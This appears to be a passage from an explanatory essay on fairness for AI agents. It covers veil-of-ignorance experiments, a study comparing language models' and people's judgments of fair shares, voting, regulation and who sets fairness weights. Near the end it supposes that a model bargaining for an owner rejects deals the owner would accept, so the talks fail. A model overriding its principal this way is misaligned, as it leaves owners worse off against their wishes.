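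After the game, participants moved to a new position and chose again. In the larger descriptive study, some people who had chosen help for the disadvantaged now stood to lose from it. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. A wish to appear consistent doesn't explain this well, because only 29 per cent of those who had chosen the highest total behind the veil kept that choice when they stood to lose from it.

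Weidinger and colleagues attribute the veil's effect to thinking about fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. This comparison is biased towards fairness, because someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally give fairness as the reason. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that they tested only a harvesting assistant and that the result needs replication in other cultures.

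### Where language models are stricter than people

A company might ask a language model, instead of thousands of people, what counts as fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared seven models with 150 people who had answered the same questions in 2024. In each question, four pirates divide ten items, and the respondent judges their own share. The allocations met one of seven descriptions. Three were the familiar standards for indivisible goods: envy-freeness, proportionality (here a quarter of the whole) and EF1. The other four were:

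- Proportional up to one good: adding one item would bring the share to a quarter.
- Maximin share: the share is worth at least as much as the worst bundle in the best four-way split the respondent could make.
- Small: just below the maximin share.
- Large: at least half of the whole.

In one example, the respondent values the whole treasure at $241 and receives a share worth $58, which is $2.25 less than a quarter of the total. The respondent values two other pirates' bundles at $73 and $93. Removing the best item from either bundle would end the respondent's envy of that bundle.

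People and models ranked the main standards in the same order, with envy-free shares first, then proportional ones, then those meeting only one of the three weaker standards (EF1, proportionality up to one good and the maximin share). But people accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard, while most models accepted far fewer and the advanced reasoning models accepted almost none. Models' individual answers matched people's in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, and agreement was highest for very small and very large shares. The small Phi-4 model matched people best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the test, matched them 61 per cent of the time.

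The results also depended on which question respondents were asked. Some judged whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to keep it or swap it with another pirate's. In the table, keeping a share counts as accepting it.

| Respondent | Share is acceptable | Would not swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

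Someone can find a share fair and still want a better one, so the fall in approval among people isn't necessarily inconsistent. But a designer could report either 73 or 31 per cent approval from the same people, depending on which question they asked.

When a swap would leave neither side worse off, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 per cent of the time. Many people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. A model that stands in for people would therefore require more for itself and give up less for others. Han, Hosseini and colleagues tried to correct this by training two models on the human answers, but the models improved inconsistently, and mostly by copying the most common answer.

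### Does popularity make a rule acceptable?

A majority can vote for a rule that is worse by every measure in this debate. Suppose the owners of three agents choose between a rule where one agent always cleans, with payoffs of (0, 7, 7), and a rule where all three take turns, with payoffs of (6, 6, 6). The first rule wins because two owners gain from it, even though it has a lower total payoff, less equality and a lower payoff for the worst-off agent.

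Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect them. In their game the minority was the rich player, who could defend itself by withholding contributions. An agent that a designer can force to clean has no such defence. When the rule trained on self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the three poor players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poor players ended up worse off too.

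Behind the veil of ignorance, people can't favor the majority on the grounds that they belong to it. The veil doesn't settle which principle is right, since Harsanyi and Rawls drew opposite conclusions from it, and Buchak uses it in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* to defend a position between theirs. The dependence on wording is a separate problem, because if people stop supporting a principle when its label changes, their support is poor evidence that they accept its outcomes.

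Support is better evidence when it holds across several wordings of the question and when people keep their choice after learning that it leaves them worse off. In the veil study, 66 per cent of those who stood to lose kept their choice. The other third changed their minds, and a designer would still owe them a reason other than the vote.

### Who should set the weight?

Somebody always sets the weight, because even training on the plain total means choosing an alpha of zero. The designer is the usual candidate and knows best which objectives train reliably and what outcomes they produce, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much B's owner should give up for A's owner. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should not simply encode their own moral beliefs in systems with far-reaching effects on other people.

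An operator that owns every agent can reasonably set the balance itself, since it bears the whole loss. When the agents work for different people, the operator's interests diverge from its users'. A platform that takes a tenth of all earnings would get 1 if agent A earned 0 and agent B earned 10, but only 0.75 if each earned 3.75, so it would make more money by leaving A's owner with nothing.

Affected users know what a low reward means for them, and a vote gives them control over the operator. Besides the problem of minorities, somebody has to decide who votes. Koster and colleagues recruited people online, which suits an experiment better than a decision about particular users. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing representatives by lot, and note that voting alone leaves out deliberation, in which people change each other's minds.

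A regulator can protect a minority that would lose every vote, and can bind all operators, so that a fair operator doesn't lose business to less fair ones. But a regulator knows less about each system than its operator does, and a value of alpha set by law would produce different amounts of equality in different applications. A limit on outcomes, such as the longest delay that any user may face, would be easier to check.

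The case for public control also depends on what the system does. Gabriel, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems which shape society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification and attend to the worst-off. These requirements plausibly apply to a system that allocates public housing but not to one that schedules warehouse robots. It is less clear whether they apply to private companies. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether Rawls's principles apply only to institutions with legal power to coerce or also to others that profoundly affect people.

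The agents could also bargain on their owners' behalf. Bargaining uses information that no central planner has, and every owner has to agree to the result, but like Nash's rule, it rewards bargaining power. Language models might also reject deals that their owners would accept. If A's owner would be content with (3, 5) but the model representing A rejects any deal that gives A less than B, the talks could fail and leave the owners at (2, 2).

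A regulator could guarantee each owner at least 3, which rules out (0, 10), and let the owners choose among the remaining outcomes. Both (3, 5) and (3.75, 3.75) meet that guarantee, and their totals differ by only 0.5.
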